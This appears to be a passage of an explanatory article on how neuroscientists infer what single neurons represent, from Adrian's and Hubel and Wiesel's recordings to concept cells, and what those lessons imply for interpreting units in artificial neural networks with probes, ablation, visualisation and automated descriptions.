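# Inferring what a neuron represents: lessons from neuroscience for interpreting artificial neural networks

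## Units, recordings and what "represents" means

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends signals as brief electrical pulses, or impulses. Since the 1920s neuroscientists have recorded impulses from single neurons, looked for the sights, sounds or movements that change the rate of those impulses, and drawn conclusions such as "this neuron represents a face" or "this one represents a choice". Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, now draw the same kind of conclusion about the elements of those networks. In several well-known cases in neuroscience, later experiments narrowed the claim or showed that the analysis could have produced the same result from noise. To follow those cases, readers need some vocabulary, a rough idea of what the instruments measure, and a definition of "represents" specific enough that an experiment could count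 against a claim that uses it.

### From nerve fibres to the neuron doctrine

Early in the twentieth century, physiologists could record the electrical activity of a whole nerve, but not the far weaker signal in one of its many fibres, each of which carries the impulses of a single neuron. Edgar Adrian, in Cambridge, recorded from a single fibre using an amplifier built from radio valves, which made the signals 5,000 times larger, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's biography of him. He and the Swedish physiologist Yngve Zotterman cut away a frog's muscle until only one sense organ remained in it, stretched the muscle, and recorded the impulses in the one fibre leading from that organ (Adrian and Zotterman, 1926, *The impulses produced by sensory nerve-endings*).

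Pulling harder on a muscle changed the rate of impulses in its sensory nerve fibres, but not their size. In his Nobel lecture, Adrian (1932) described a stretch-sensing organ whose fibre fired about 10 impulses a second at first and 50 or more as the muscle lengthened. The rate depended on how fast the muscle lengthened as well as how far, so a given rate did not correspond to a single amount of stretch. The rate also declined under a constant stimulus. Adrian did not think this mattered much to the animal, because a stimulus normally affects many sense organs and its effect depends on "the composite message in many nerve fibres".

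The American physiologist Haldan Keffer Hartline applied the method to the eye. In his 1967 Nobel lecture, he recalled that dissecting a single fibre out of a vertebrate's optic nerve had seemed hopeless. He worked instead on the inner surface of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, where the fibres lie spread out in a thin sheet. He lifted a small bundle from a frog's eye and split it until one active fibre was left. About 20 per cent of the fibres fired for as long as a light was on, about half fired briefly when it went on and again when it went off, and about 30 per cent fired only when it went off. In 1938 Hartline called the patch of retina on which light had to fall for a fibre to respond its "receptive field". In the frog it was roughly a millimetre across, but it grew when he used a brighter spot, so its measured size depended on the stimulus.

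Hartline's fibres responded to light at a particular place and time. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that the frog's retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, fell into five classes, each responding to its own pattern in space and time. Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who had worked on the same cells, admitted in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that neither he nor Hartline had believed much of this at first. He came to accept it, and his "neuron doctrine" of 1972 went much further. It held that what a person perceives corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names, and that rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that the thing is there. *The neuron doctrine of binocular rivalry* (2013), a chapter on what happens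 when the two eyes receive conflicting pictures, calls neurons whose firing matches a percept the "holy grail" of neurophysiologists since then. Adrian had measured what makes a fibre fire, but Barlow's doctrine is about what the firing means for the rest of the brain, which a recording from one cell cannot establish.

### Tuning, selectivity and population codes

A unit is the single element whose activity someone measures; in the brain, a neuron. Its tuning is the way its activity varies as one property of the input or the behaviour varies. Suppose an experimenter plays five equally loud tones to an animal and counts impulses in two neurons (the numbers are invented):

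| Tone (Hz) | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A (impulses per second) | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Neuron B (impulses per second) | 5 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

Each row is a tuning curve. Neuron A's curve peaks at 1,000 Hz, and a physiologist would probably label it a 1,000 Hz cell.

Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of inputs than to others. A common index takes the response to the best class and the average response to the rest, and divides their difference by their sum. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to its best class scores 1. Neuron A scores (50 − 12.5) / (50 + 12.5) = 0.6. The score also depends on which tones are tested. If the experimenter had left out 500 and 2,000 Hz, the same neuron would have scored 0.82.

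A unit's receptive field is the part of the input, and the pattern within it, that changes the unit's activity. For Hartline's fibres it is a patch of retina, and for neuron A it is a band of pitches. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that many researchers use the term loosely to mean the "preferred stimulus", the one input that produces the largest response.

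If neuron A fires at 20 impulses a second, the tone could be 500 or 2,000 Hz. Neuron B distinguishes them, since it fires at 5 for the lower tone and 50 for the higher. This is a small population code, in which the joint activity of several units carries information that no single unit need carry alone. Five equally likely tones leave an uncertainty of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Neuron A alone removes 1.52 bits of that, because rates of 5 and 20 each leave two tones possible. A and B together remove all of it, because no two tones give the same pair of rates. Real neurons are noisier, and a change of loudness would make this method unreliable, because a soft tone of 1,000 Hz might also bring neuron A down to 20.

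### What a brain scanner measures

Recording from single neurons requires an electrode in the brain, which few people have a medical reason to accept, so much of the evidence on humans comes from functional MRI. The scanner measures the BOLD ("blood-oxygen-level-dependent") signal, a magnetic trace of how much oxygen the blood carries, which changes over several seconds after neurons in a region become more active. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, stresses that this signal reflects impulses only indirectly. Activity at the junctions between neurons and the metabolism of the brain's supporting cells also contribute to it, and nobody has worked out in detail how these combine.

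The scanner produces one value for each voxel, a small box of tissue often two or three millimetres on a side. Vilarroya quotes the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes as saying that this value pools "many thousand neurons per voxel". That figure is, if anything, low, because human cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons per cubic millimetre, and a 3 mm voxel therefore covers roughly half a million to a million. If half of them fired for faces and the other half for houses, the voxel could give the same signal for both.

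The pattern across many voxels can reveal some of the information that single voxels don't. In multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), researchers train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to tell from a few hundred voxels which kind of picture a person was looking at. When the classifier succeeds, researchers often write that the region represents the difference between the kinds of picture.

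### Units in artificial networks

An artificial network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the activities of units in the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function: a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The output is the unit's activity, so a layer of 4,096 units turns every input into a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each unit. Researchers can read all of these numbers for any input, which physiologists cannot do with a brain.

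Researchers who study artificial networks have borrowed the physiologist's methods. Barrett and colleagues describe activation maximisation, in which a program constructs the image that activates a chosen unit most strongly. In networks that classify images, early units respond to edges, much like the cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex in 1959. Later units respond to textures, and the last ones to whole categories of object. Researchers cannot find a sensible description for some units in the middle layers, possibly because the single unit is the wrong element to describe. Networks can store more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space ("superposition"). Researchers now try to separate these features with auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders.

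A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some variable from a network's internal activity. To test whether the tenth layer of a language model carries the tense of a sentence, a researcher could run a few thousand sentences through the model and record the layer's activity for each. They would then fit a weighted sum that separates past from present on most of the sentences, and test it on the rest. If the probe gets 95 per cent right where guessing gets 50, the layer carries information about tense, or about something that goes along with tense in those sentences, such as the word "yesterday". Neuroscientists call the same thing a decoder, and the classifiers used in MVPA are decoders for voxels. The probe is not part of the model, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

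Ablation means removing a unit's contribution, by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and measuring how the output changes. Barrett and colleagues review experiments from 2018 in which researchers deleted units from image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. Deleting highly selective units reduced overall accuracy about as much as deleting less selective ones. A second group found that the largest loss in accuracy for any single category correlated only weakly with selectivity, with a magnitude of about 0.22, and many highly selective units were unimportant. Deleting a unit may have no effect because other units carry the same information, and setting it to zero may do harm only because later layers never normally receive a zero from it.

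Resampling avoids part of that problem by replacing a unit's activity with its value on a different input. For example, a language model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". A researcher can also run the model on "The key to the cabinet", copy one unit's activity from that run into the first, and check whether the model now favours "is". If it does, the unit's value affects the output in the direction we would expect if the unit represents grammatical number, which ablation can't show. The two inputs must differ as little as possible apart from number, or another difference may explain the effect. The network produces the copied value on the second input, but it may never produce that value in combination with the rest of the activity in the first run.

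### Three conditions for "unit U represents X"

Probes, ablation and resampling give evidence about different things, and the word "represents" tends to run them together. It helps to split the claim into three conditions:

1. Information: U carries information about X. Someone who learns U's activity should change the probabilities they give to the possible values of X.
2. Use: later stages use that information. What happens downstream depends on U's activity, and depends on it because of what it carries about X.
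3. Error: U's state can be wrong about X. U can be in the state that goes with X when X is absent, and that counts as a mistake.

A car's rear springs meet the information condition but not the other two. As the tank fills, the car gets heavier and the springs shorten a little, so their length carries information about the fuel level, and an engineer with enough data could train a decent probe on it. But nothing in the car uses the springs' length. And if the owner loads a suitcase when the tank is empty, the springs may shorten as much as they would under a full tank, but they are not mistaken about the fuel. The fuel gauge meets all three conditions. Its needle follows the fuel level, the driver uses it to decide when to stop for petrol, and if the float in the tank sticks at half, the gauge gives a wrong reading and a driver who trusts it can run out of fuel.

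Philosophers have long distinguished representations from natural signs by requiring that a representation can be wrong. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, give the usual examples of natural signs: smoke carries information about a fire and tree rings about a tree's age, but neither can misrepresent anything.

The possibility of error is also the hardest condition to test. Recordings and probes provide evidence about information, while ablation, resampling and, in brains, electrical stimulation provide evidence about use. Testing for error requires cases where U is active without X and later stages respond as though X were present. Even then, a critic can redescribe the result. A neuron that fires for faces and occasionally for a house may be wrong about the house, or it may represent "faces and certain houses"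 and be right every time. Calling it wrong requires some basis, apart from the firing itself, for saying what the neuron is supposed to indicate. For the gauge, that basis is the manufacturer's purpose. For organs, philosophers of biology usually appeal to natural selection or a similar process. The heart, for example, exists because it pumps blood. Training might play the same role for an artificial network, though that analogy needs an argument.

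### How researchers use the word

In 2016 the psychiatrist Oscar Vilarroya emailed 266 researchers whose recent papers used "represent" in the sense of "stand for". Half worked with MVPA and half on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. He asked how they intuitively defined representation and how one might measure it. He got 102 usable replies, with nearly as many definitions. All but one respondent agreed that a representation needs two components, something neural and something in the environment. Vilarroya thought most could accept a minimal definition of a representation as a pattern of neural activity that "stands for some environmental feature" in the brain's internal workings.

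The respondents accepted more or less any reliable correlation as a measure of representation, at any scale from single cells to networks. Vilarroya drew a fuller and stricter list of criteria from their replies and from the literature. The activity should be able to do its job when the thing it stands for is absent. An observer must be able to identify that thing independently, so as to tell, for example, that the animal has mistaken a fox for a rabbit. The thing must also matter to the organism. Vilarroya gives the example of a scientist who finds activity that reliably tracks "things that weigh less than 125 g". Without separate evidence that this category means anything to the animal, the correlation may be spurious. One respondent warned that some so-called representations would prove "merely epiphenomenal", informative to the experimenter but of no consequence to the brain. The community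 therefore seems to hold something close to the use and error conditions as an ideal, while mostly measuring information. This conclusion is tentative because the survey covered only two specialities and 38 per cent of those asked replied.

Favela and Machery described experiments to people and asked them to apply the word "represents" rather than define it. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed 520: 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each read four short accounts of a brain responding to pictures of faces or other things, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it.

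When asked outright, a very large majority said that cognition involves representations, but they were much less sure about particular cases. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about", but for "represents" their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around that midpoint instead of splitting into two camps. It made almost no difference whether the activity came from one neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but among neuroscientists this effect was negligible. In another scenario, some participants learned that the area fed into a larger network for recognising faces, which is relevant to the use condition. Favela and Machery found no sign that this affected willingness to say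 "represents". When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists declined to call that a misrepresentation.

Favela and Machery tentatively take this as evidence that the concept is imprecise. They also mention a more charitable reading, that the respondents may not have thought they were looking at representations. A careful scientist who reads about one correlation in one experiment ought to be noncommittal. But learning of a downstream role should then have changed the respondents' answers, and it apparently did not. However, a sentence or two and a pair of diagrams are a weak way to convey such a role, and a single stray response to a house looks more like noise than error.

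If the concept is that vague, neuroscientists could drop it and just describe what neurons respond to, what information they carry and how their activity changes over time. Favela and Machery note that the mathematical tools for this exist. Neuroscientists could instead reform the concept by specifying what kind of dependence on the stimulus and what kind of use a representation requires, and how it differs from a natural sign. Favela and Machery do not choose between these options, but they give an example of the problems vagueness causes. Motor areas of the brain become active when people think about certain concepts. Some researchers consider this activity part of the concept's representation and others consider it incidental, and more scans will not settle the disagreement unless researchers agree on what "representation" means.

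The reply is that the word "represents" helps explain behaviour. Vilarroya observes that researchers use representations to explain things such as how animals find their way efficiently, and that they have produced good science without a definition. The second point is weaker than it looks, since researchers in a productive field can still argue past one another, as they have over the motor areas. The first is harder to dismiss. "Responds to" and "carries information about" are enough to describe Hartline's fibres, but they leave out part of the explanation for the stranded driver. Someone using only those terms can list the position of the float, the angle of the needle and the driver's failure to stop for fuel, but what connects these facts is that the gauge indicated half a tank when the tank was empty.

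## Oriented edges in visual cortex: descriptions depend on the stimuli tried

"Edge detector" is probably the best-known description of any neuron in the cerebral cortex. It comes from experiments on cats that the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began in 1958, and for which they shared a Nobel Prize in 1981. They recorded from primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, which arrive through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Most of their observations still stand, but the inference from "this cell responds to edges" to "this cell is there to detect edges" is weak.

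### The edge of a glass slide

Hubel and Wiesel worked in the laboratory of Stephen Kuffler, who had shown that a ganglion cell in the cat's retina has a round receptive field, made up of a centre and a surrounding ring. In some cells, light on the centre raises the firing rate and light on the ring lowers it. In others, the effects are reversed. Hubel and Wiesel planned to map cortical cells in the same way, with small spots of light.

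In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that for about a month the cells he and Wiesel recorded from hardly responded. They held one cell for nine hours and got no response for the first three or four. Then, as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector, the cell fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and only when that line was within a narrow range of orientations. They took months to convince themselves that this was not an optical artefact. The best evidence was that successive cells on a single electrode track preferred different orientations, which a flaw in the optics would not explain.

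Hubel and Wiesel were mapping the cell with spots and rings when they discovered by accident that it responded to a line. In earlier recordings from awake cats, Hubel had found many cells that he could not influence at all. Without the shadow, this cell might have seemed unresponsive too.

### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel used 24 cats for their first full report (1959) and 40 for the longer study that followed, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They anaesthetised each cat, paralysed it to keep its eyes still, and placed it facing a screen 1.5 metres away. While advancing a tungsten electrode through the cortex, they kept still or moving shapes of light on the screen so that they would be less likely to miss cells that are silent without a stimulus.

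Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the 303 cells in their 1962 study as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory regions, as in the retina, but they lie side by side with straight, parallel borders. A toy model shows why such a cell responds most strongly to one orientation. The model cell's receptive field is three pixels by three, and the cell multiplies the light at each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 2 in the middle column and −1 in the columns on either side. A vertical bar of brightness 1 down the middle gives 3 × 2 = 6. A horizontal bar gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 in any row, and uniform light also gives 0. In real simple cells, diffuse light likewise had little or no effect, and tilting a bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

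Hubel and Wiesel could therefore use a map made with small spots to predict, at least roughly, how a simple cell would respond to shapes they had not yet shown it. Successful predictions are good evidence for a description, but Hubel and Wiesel did not have this evidence for every cell. They studied 117 of the 233 cells they classed as simple mainly with moving shapes, and acknowledged that some of these might prove to be complex.

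The other 70 cells were complex, and their responses to spots did not predict their responses to other shapes. They still preferred lines of a particular orientation, but the line could be anywhere in the receptive field. One cell responded to a vertical edge at any position along 16 degrees of the visual field. Another responded only weakly to every projected stimulus, but fired vigorously when the experimenters put a piece of black tape on the bright screen. The projector's dark bars had probably been too pale because light scattered inside it. Without the tape, the experimenters would have recorded the cell as having no strong preference.

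Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme for both types. A simple cell would receive input from geniculate cells whose round fields lie in a row, so that a line along the row excites them all. A complex cell would receive input from several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions, so that a line anywhere in the area excites at least one. They called the scheme tentative and warned that once spots fail, the experimenter depends on trial and error, with "a risk of over- or under-estimating the complexity of the most effective stimuli".

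Orientation tuning is among the most reliable results in the field, and other laboratories have found it in monkeys and many other mammals. Hubel still described the exact connections behind it as unknown in his 1981 lecture. In 1995, Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso found evidence for the first half of the scheme, in which geniculate cells drive simple cells, by recording from both at the same time. When a geniculate cell drove a simple cell directly, the centre of its receptive field usually lay over a region of the same type, excitatory or inhibitory, in the simple cell's receptive field. The second half, in which simple cells drive complex cells, is less certain. Some complex cells receive geniculate input directly, and physiologists still argue about whether simple and complex cells are two classes or the ends of a continuum.

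Hubel and Wiesel found cells that respond best to a line of limited length, and named them "hypercomplex" because they assumed the cells formed the next stage after complex cells. Bogdan Dreher then found the same preference in cells that were simple in every other way. Hubel and Wiesel withdrew the label, and by 1981 Hubel preferred "end-stopped", which describes the response without implying the cell's place in a hierarchy.

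### How much of V1 the usual account covers

By the 2000s most physiologists described a V1 neuron as a filter like the toy one above, adjusted for overall contrast and to keep the firing rate from falling below zero. In *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, Olshausen estimated how much of V1 this description explains. He and David Field published the full argument in 2005, in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* They multiplied the share of V1 neurons that experimenters have in effect studied, which they put at about 0.4, by the share of those neurons' response variance that the models predict, about 0.3 to 0.4. The product is 0.12 to 0.16, so about 85 per cent remains unexplained.

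The 0.4 comes from an argument about sampling. The brain's energy supply limits cortical neurons to an average of about one impulse a second, but the neurons in published studies fire faster than that. Experimenters find cells by detecting their impulses with an electrode, so they must have missed many quiet ones. The other number comes from testing the models on natural images and films, a harder test than the bars and gratings that physiologists had used to build them. In an example from Olshausen's talk, the prediction from a neuron's receptive field has a correlation of 0.36 with its actual impulse counts, so it explains about 13 per cent of the variance.

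The multiplication counts every neglected neuron as entirely unexplained. If the quiet cells follow the same rules as the others, the share explained rises to 30 or 40 per cent. But nobody could assume that, and the gap for natural images remains either way. Part of that gap comes from the choice of filter. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared two kinds of model of monkey V1 neurons. One kind starts from Gabor filters, which are striped patches that fade at the edges and are the standard formula for an edge detector. The other starts from more varied and complicated shapes, and it predicted the responses much better, especially in neurons that earlier tests had classified as selective for complex patterns.

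### Edge-like units in a network that never saw an edge

Even if a filter predicted a cell's responses perfectly, we could still be wrong about the cell's job, as Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski showed in *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988). They trained a small artificial network with 122 input, 27 middle-layer and 24 output units. The input units had round receptive fields like those of retinal cells. Each training image showed a smoothly curved surface under a light, and the network had to output how strongly the surface curved and in which directions.

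After training the network, Lehky and Sejnowski tested its middle units with bars of light, as a physiologist would. Like simple cells, many had elongated excitatory and inhibitory regions and preferred one orientation. A physiologist would have labelled them edge or bar detectors. But the training images contained no edges or bars, and the network used these units to work out curvature from gradual changes in shading.

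The toy filter illustrates why. Its weights of −1, 2 and −1 give a large response to a bright line and a smaller one to a surface that is brightest along the middle and darkens to both sides. A later unit could use this output to find the outline of a leaf or to estimate how round a pipe is, and the filter's incoming weights don't favour either use. Lehky and Sejnowski proposed that a unit's function also depends on its "projective field", the pattern of its outgoing connections. Their network does not show that the cat's simple cells compute curvature. A defender of edge detection could reply that V1 cells may well serve both purposes, but that would still mean the receptive field had not settled their function.

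### Images made to drive a neuron

Trial and error with bars and tape covers a tiny part of what an animal might see. In 2019 two groups published methods that let a neuron's own responses guide the search. Carlos Ponce and colleagues, in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, worked with monkeys and recorded mainly from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Their procedure runs as follows:

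1. Take a generative network, trained in advance on photographs, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image.
2. Make a few dozen random lists, show the monkey each resulting image for a fraction of a second, and count the neuron's impulses.
3. Keep the lists that produced the strongest responses, combine parts of them into new lists, and add small random changes.
4. Show the new images and repeat, generation after generation, until the response stops rising.

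The final images usually made the neuron fire more than any photograph in a large comparison set. Some resembled parts of faces. Others combined shapes, colours and textures in ways that did not match any nameable object, and an experimenter choosing from categories such as "face" and "house" would not have tried them.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo, in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), used a model instead of the animal's live responses to guide changes to images. They recorded responses to a set of images in V4, a stage between V1 and inferotemporal cortex, and fitted a weighted sum of the units in an image-recognition network to predict each site's responses. From the fitted model they calculated how to change every pixel to raise the predicted response, and changed the image in small steps. When they showed the finished images to the monkeys,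 a site typically responded about 39 per cent more strongly than it did to its best natural image. The model had not been fitted to the new images or the responses to them, so the result is evidence that it had captured something about the neurons. The result doesn't show what the model had captured, because the model has millions of weights and the images are often hard to describe in words.

### Sentences for monkey neurons

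Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to describe in words what neurons in visual cortex respond to. They used "digital twins", models that predict each neuron's response to any image, and kept the reasonably accurate ones, which covered 438 neurons in V1 (84 per cent of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52 per cent). They ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin and picked the 15 with the highest predicted response. For neurons active enough for suppression to be visible, they also picked the 15 with the lowest. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each picture and then, from the captions alone, a short description of what the neuron responds to. For one V4 neuron, it described an eye-like feature with strong contrast. Its descriptions of V1 neurons mentioned orientation, stripe width and light-dark contrast, although the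 prompts contained no neuroscience.

To test a description, Lad and colleagues used an image generator to make new pictures from it. They shifted, rotated and scaled each picture to suit the neuron, then used the twin to predict the neuron's response. As a control, they did the same with random photographs. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best picture reached each part of their range of responses to photographs.

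| | Top 5% | Top 1% | Bottom 5% | Bottom 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, pictures from descriptions | 96.1 | 84.4 | 97.6 | 78.9 |
| V4, random photographs | 8.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| V1, pictures from descriptions | 96.1 | 80.6 | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| V1, random photographs | 8.1 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 4.0 |

The gap between descriptions and random photographs is large, so the descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, or at least about the twins. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that no monkey saw any of the generated pictures, and that the caption writer, the image generator and the V4 twins all learned from similar collections of photographs and may agree for that reason. The V4 figures also leave out the 48 per cent of recorded neurons that the twins predicted poorly, which could well be the hardest to describe.

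The test is also easier than the percentages suggest. The top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, and the language model based its description on 15 of them. If a neuron responds to glossy dark spheres and almost as strongly to zebra stripes, a description that mentions only spheres still passes, because the generator draws only spheres. The test also doesn't cover the middle of the range, where most responses lie. Lad and colleagues separately checked whether pairs of neurons with similar responses also had similar descriptions. The two sets of similarities correlated at only 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, which suggests that the descriptions leave out a lot.

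### Top-activating examples

The usual starting point for units in language models is the same as for the monkey neurons. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, sorts the passages by the unit's activity, and reads the top ten or twenty. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a serious flaw in this method. They listed the sentences that most activated a given unit in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, for each of several collections, including Quora questions, Wikipedia and books. The top sentences within one collection often had an obvious theme, but the top sentences for the same unit in another collection often had a different one.

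Sorting towns by latitude produces the same effect. The northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps and the northernmost in Norway are fishing ports, but latitude doesn't measure altitude or fishing. Similarly, each collection of text covers only part of BERT's activation space. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction tend to be close together and resemble one another, regardless of what that direction represents in other text.

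For image networks, researchers often use activation maximisation instead, which they call feature visualisation. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a unit, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. They cite Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise, like the grey speckle of an untuned television. Suppose each of an image's 10,000 pixels varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1, and the unit's activity rises with the image's probability under this noise. The most probable image has every pixel at mid-grey, but almost all actual noise images lie at a distance of about √10,000 = 100 from it. The optimisation therefore returns a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the unit in practice.

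Experiments have added to these doubts. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people examples for a unit in an image network and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People were right 82 per cent of the time when the examples were synthesised images and 92 per cent when they were ordinary photographs, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), altered networks so that the visualisation of a unit showed an unrelated picture, while the networks responded to ordinary photographs as before. This is possible because the optimisation that produces the visualisation passes through images unlike any photograph, and a network can behave quite differently on those images.

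### Scoring a description

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to score descriptions of neurons in language models. One model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict the neuron's activity at each word of new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the main processing layers of GPT-2 XL, and only a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) examined the descriptions with the best scores and found that even these made many wrong predictions about which words activate the neuron. Interventions on the neurons also gave little evidence that the model used them as described.

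Scores were still moderate in 2026. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows each unit several descriptions and rewrites each one up to five times based on its score. It covers three open models, using the 200 most frequently active units in each of four layers. Average correlations ran from 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.56 to 0.59 in Qwen3-4B. The lowest of these accounts for about 15 per cent of the variance and the highest for about 44 per cent. Units averaged about five separate meanings in Llama and a little over two in the other models. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10, but it keeps whichever version scores best on the test text, so a final score on that same text would be somewhat inflated.

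An earlier automatic method described one unit in the fifth layer of Llama as active on the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn, Stillwater and Rolla, often near the name of a university. Liu and colleagues' method produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla" in any context, towns known for an institution or event, and the name of any town anywhere in the world. All of these descriptions fit the top examples, but they imply different responses to "Paris" and to a person whose surname is Rolla. We can distinguish between them only by testing new inputs, including some that might activate the unit weakly or not at all.

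A description should therefore predict the unit's responses across its whole range of activity, on inputs that were not used to write the description. Top examples cover very little of that range. If a unit is active on 1 per cent of a million passages, the top 20 are 0.2 per cent of the passages that activate it. Even a description that predicted all of the unit's responses would cover only what activates the unit, not what the unit does to the output. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature with descriptions based on the feature's effect on the model's output. The first kind often missed that effect, and combining the two worked best. Lehky and Sejnowski made much the same argument about projective fields in 1988.

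### Curve detectors

The evidence for a description has been strongest for about ten units in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues argued that each of these units detects curved lines of a particular orientation. Images synthesised to activate the units and the photographs that activated them most both showed curves, but this alone would be weak evidence. They then sampled photographs from the whole range of one unit's activity and sorted them by hand. Photographs that strongly activated the unit almost always contained a curve of the right orientation. As activity fell, the curves became rougher and other shapes became more common.

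Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves and varied their radius and orientation, much as Hubel and Wiesel had varied their slits of light. As a curve rotated, one unit's activity fell while the next unit's rose, and together the units in the group covered every orientation. They traced this pattern to the incoming weights, through which each unit adds up inputs from earlier line and curve units arranged along an arc. They then used this account to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and the resulting units responded to curves much as the originals did.

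The results of these tests could have conflicted. A unit that responded only to round objects in photographs would probably not have responded to line drawings, and a mistaken account of the weights would not have produced working curve detectors. The outgoing weights also fit the description, because later units combine the curve units into detectors for circles, spirals and other rounded shapes. Hubel and Wiesel could not see how later cells in a cat's brain used the output of the cell they were recording.

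## Concept cells: how selective a neuron is when it answers to one person

Researchers can test a unit on curves of every radius and orientation, but they can't test a neuron on every person. A neuron that fires for one actress and for none of the other eighty pictures in an experiment might also fire for hundreds of people and things the experiment didn't include. Neuroscientists reported such neurons in the human brain in 2005, and much of the argument since then has been about how many other things they respond to.

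### Grandmother cells

In about 1969 Jerome Lettvin, who had classified the frog's retinal cells ten years earlier, told his students at MIT a story about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who found and removed all of the several thousand neurons that represented a patient's mother. The patient was left with no concept of her. In the story, the surgeon next turned to the neurons that represent grandmothers, and "grandmother cell" became the usual name for a neuron that responds to one person or thing, however it appears, and to nothing else.

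The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. He extended Hubel and Wiesel's sequence of simple and complex cells upwards. People notice faces and objects rather than lines and corners, so he assumed that the highest stages contain "gnostic units", each responsible for a single familiar perception. He also cited patients who could no longer recognise one particular kind of thing after brain damage.

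Critics' objection that the grandmother neuron might die applies only if a single neuron represents each person, which neither Konorski nor Lettvin believed. Recordings from monkeys were a bigger problem for the idea. Charles Gross and his colleagues found neurons in inferotemporal cortex that responded to faces, but a typical face cell responded to many different faces and its firing changed when the head turned, so identity seemed to need a population code.

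### Recordings from epilepsy patients

When drugs do not control a person's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips can pick up the impulses of nearby neurons. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe of eight such patients in 21 sessions. This region includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories.

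In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. The experimenters identified the pictures that had triggered a response in any unit. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, along with other pictures, for an average of 89 in total. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. A unit counted as responsive if its typical response to at least one picture was two or more impulses and exceeded its resting level by five standard deviations.

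| | Units | Share of all units | Share of responsive units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 | 100% | |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 13% | 100% |
| Responded consistently to different pictures of one person or thing | 51 | 5% | 39% |
| Responded to a person or thing and to the written name | 8 | 0.8% | 6% |

About two-thirds of the recorded units were "multi-units", the pooled impulses of several neurons that the software could not separate. On average, a responsive unit reacted to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures, or two or three per session.

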